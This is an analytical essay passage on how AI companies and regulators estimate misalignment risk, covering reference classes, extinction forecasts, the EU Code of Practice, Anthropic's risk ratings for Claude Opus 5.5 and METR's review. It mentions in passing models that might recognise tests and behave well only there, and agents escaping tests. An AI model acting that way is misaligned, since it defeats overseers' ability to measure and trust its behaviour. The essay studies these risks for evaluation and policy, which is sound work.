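Before release, a new model has no record in ordinary use, so companies look to earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) compared it with Claude Fable 5, which the company had rated as posing very low alignment risk. It reported that Opus 5 was not more capable overall and showed "no new concerning alignment properties". Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents six days later.

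Past models are relevant evidence if the company trained the new one in a similar way, but there are few of them. Suppose ten earlier models had no severe hidden misalignment. Even if one in four such models had it, there would be about a 6% chance of finding none in ten, so the record alone can't show that the problem is very rare. The record may also omit hidden misalignment, because the company would count a model with an undiscovered serious fault as a success. The court that sentenced Shonubi had the opposite problem, since its records included only couriers whom customs officers had caught.

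A reference class is harder to find when the outcome is a catastrophe that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that human extinction caused by AI has no reference class. A car insurer, by contrast, can start with drivers in the same city and then take account of age and type of car. Its estimates might vary by about 20% depending on the records it uses, which is accurate enough for its purposes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn how likely we are to develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it from the classes people have proposed, which include animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths.

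Without past cases, a forecaster could use a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but Narayanan and Kapoor think no adequate theory of AI risk exists, so forecasters have to rely on judgement. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, and the median among forecasters with strong records was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of skill at predicting rare events, because exaggerating tiny risks barely hurts a forecaster's score. They conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on such estimates, though they accept that forecasts may help companies.

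They accept that extinction from AI differs from a car accident only in degree, and critics can use this against them. They report that the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who defends forecasting, thinks we can find reference classes even for events that seem unique. In 2015, no country had left the euro, but forecasters could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Each class gives forecasters a starting point, although different classes may lead to different estimates.

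A better reply is that astronomers estimate the frequency of asteroid impacts larger than any they have observed by extrapolating from thousands of small ones. AI companies now have records of small incidents, and Jones and colleagues extrapolated from 900 queries to the worst of 90,000. We could use such methods to estimate the probability of an early step towards a catastrophe, such as an agent escaping from a test. But no known law connects the frequency of break-ins with the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system, so Narayanan and Kapoor seem right to distrust a precise probability of extinction. That doesn't mean the probability is low, and a government that doesn't use the experts' figures still has to decide how much protection to require.

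### The European Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how companies can meet the safety requirements of the EU's AI Act. The Code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and companies may show that they comply with the Act in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

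The Code's term for tendencies is "propensities". According to the law firm BCLP, the Code's appendix lists several as possible sources of serious risk, including lawlessness and misalignment with human intent. Companies that sign the Code agree to evaluate their models' "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Affordances are roughly the tools and access a model has. Signatories also estimate the probability and severity of each risk.

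Tendencies matter less when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. Under the Code, companies must sort risks into tiers defined by capabilities, and they "may additionally" define the tiers by propensities. So if Models A and B had the same capabilities, a company could put them in the same tier even though A was four times as likely to misbehave in a goal conflict. The emphasis on capabilities is understandable because they are easier to measure. The Code also calls for a safety margin to cover weaknesses in the tests, such as a failure to bring out a model's full abilities.

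Before putting a model on the market, a company must give regulators a report on how it expects people to use the model, what it is assuming about that use, and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its case for release. For each relevant evaluation, the report must describe the tasks and scoring and include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs. These requirements cover much of what an operational profile would contain. However, they do not require the company to state how common each kind of use will be or to weight its results accordingly, and the company may give "moderate" as its estimate of a risk.

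The Code also lets a company use an earlier model as a reference. If the company can justify calling a new model "similarly safe or safer", it does not have to give outside evaluators the access to the new model that the Code otherwise requires after release.

### The "low" rating for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". It gives no misbehaviour rate for this risk and refers readers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August.

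The *Risk Report* argues much as a safety case does. It distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour generally, from misalignment that appears only in some contexts. It gives four kinds of evidence against severe, undetected pervasive misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, how Anthropic trained the models, and its alignment tests. It judges that each makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes that it is "very unlikely". That conclusion is reasonable if the four kinds of evidence are largely independent. But if a model could recognise tests and behave well in them, both the alignment tests and the experience with earlier models would be less reliable.

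The *Risk Report* argues that context-dependent misalignment has low expected harm and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It says catastrophic harm is less likely to come from customers' use than from Anthropic's own use. But it acknowledges that some such misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

The new tests of Opus 5.5 used several kinds of context. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated behavioural audit used roughly 2,000 scenarios. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best scores so far on this audit. Anthropic had also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, though it says the testing "still has limits". Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often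 than the other models compared in separate tests as a coding and computer-use agent, which left out the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in its products.

If a model ran once in each of two thousand scenarios and caused no simulated catastrophe, we could be 95% confident only that the rate in scenarios of that kind was below about 0.15%. That bound is too high to establish a low probability of catastrophe by itself, so the "low" rating depends mainly on the argument about causes and safeguards.

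Anthropic had previously rated this risk "very low". In its account of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two other models, Anthropic attributes the change in rating to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic thinks its arguments "likely still support" the old rating. These positions are compatible, because an incident can make a company less sure that its argument covers every important context without showing which step is wrong. The cybersecurity tests are unlike most customers' use, but they are part of how AI companies use their own models, and more of the danger is likely to come from that use, according to the *Risk Report*.

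Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) present METR's external review of the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and its feedback didn't change METR's conclusions. Reviewers working only from the report can find gaps in its reasoning, but they can't check whether Anthropic tested the right contexts.

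### What a reported rate must state

A decision-maker who wants to use somebody else's misbehaviour rate needs to know:

1. which system the evaluators tested, including its standing instructions and any filters or monitors;
2. what they counted as misbehaviour, who or what judged it, and whether the figure is a share of runs, actions or something else;
3. which contexts they used, how they chose them, and the rate in each kind of context;
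4. how they weighted the contexts in any average, and whose use the weights represent;
5. how many runs they made, with what sampling settings, and whether the runs could influence each other;
6. how often the model appeared to recognise the test;
7. what changes in the model, its tools or its users would make the figure out of date.

The separate rates are more useful than the average, because readers can apply their own weights. "Model A misbehaved in 0.13% of runs" is little help to a bank. If the evaluators instead report 0.01% for ordinary tasks and 20% for goal conflicts, and the bank expects conflicts in 2% of its tasks, it can calculate its own rate of 0.41%. Similarly, Romero and colleagues wrote the questions for each tendency in ten contexts, including financial advice and cybersecurity, so the bank could look at the financial questions alone. The bank would still have to judge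 whether the conflicts its staff will create are enough like the ones in the test.
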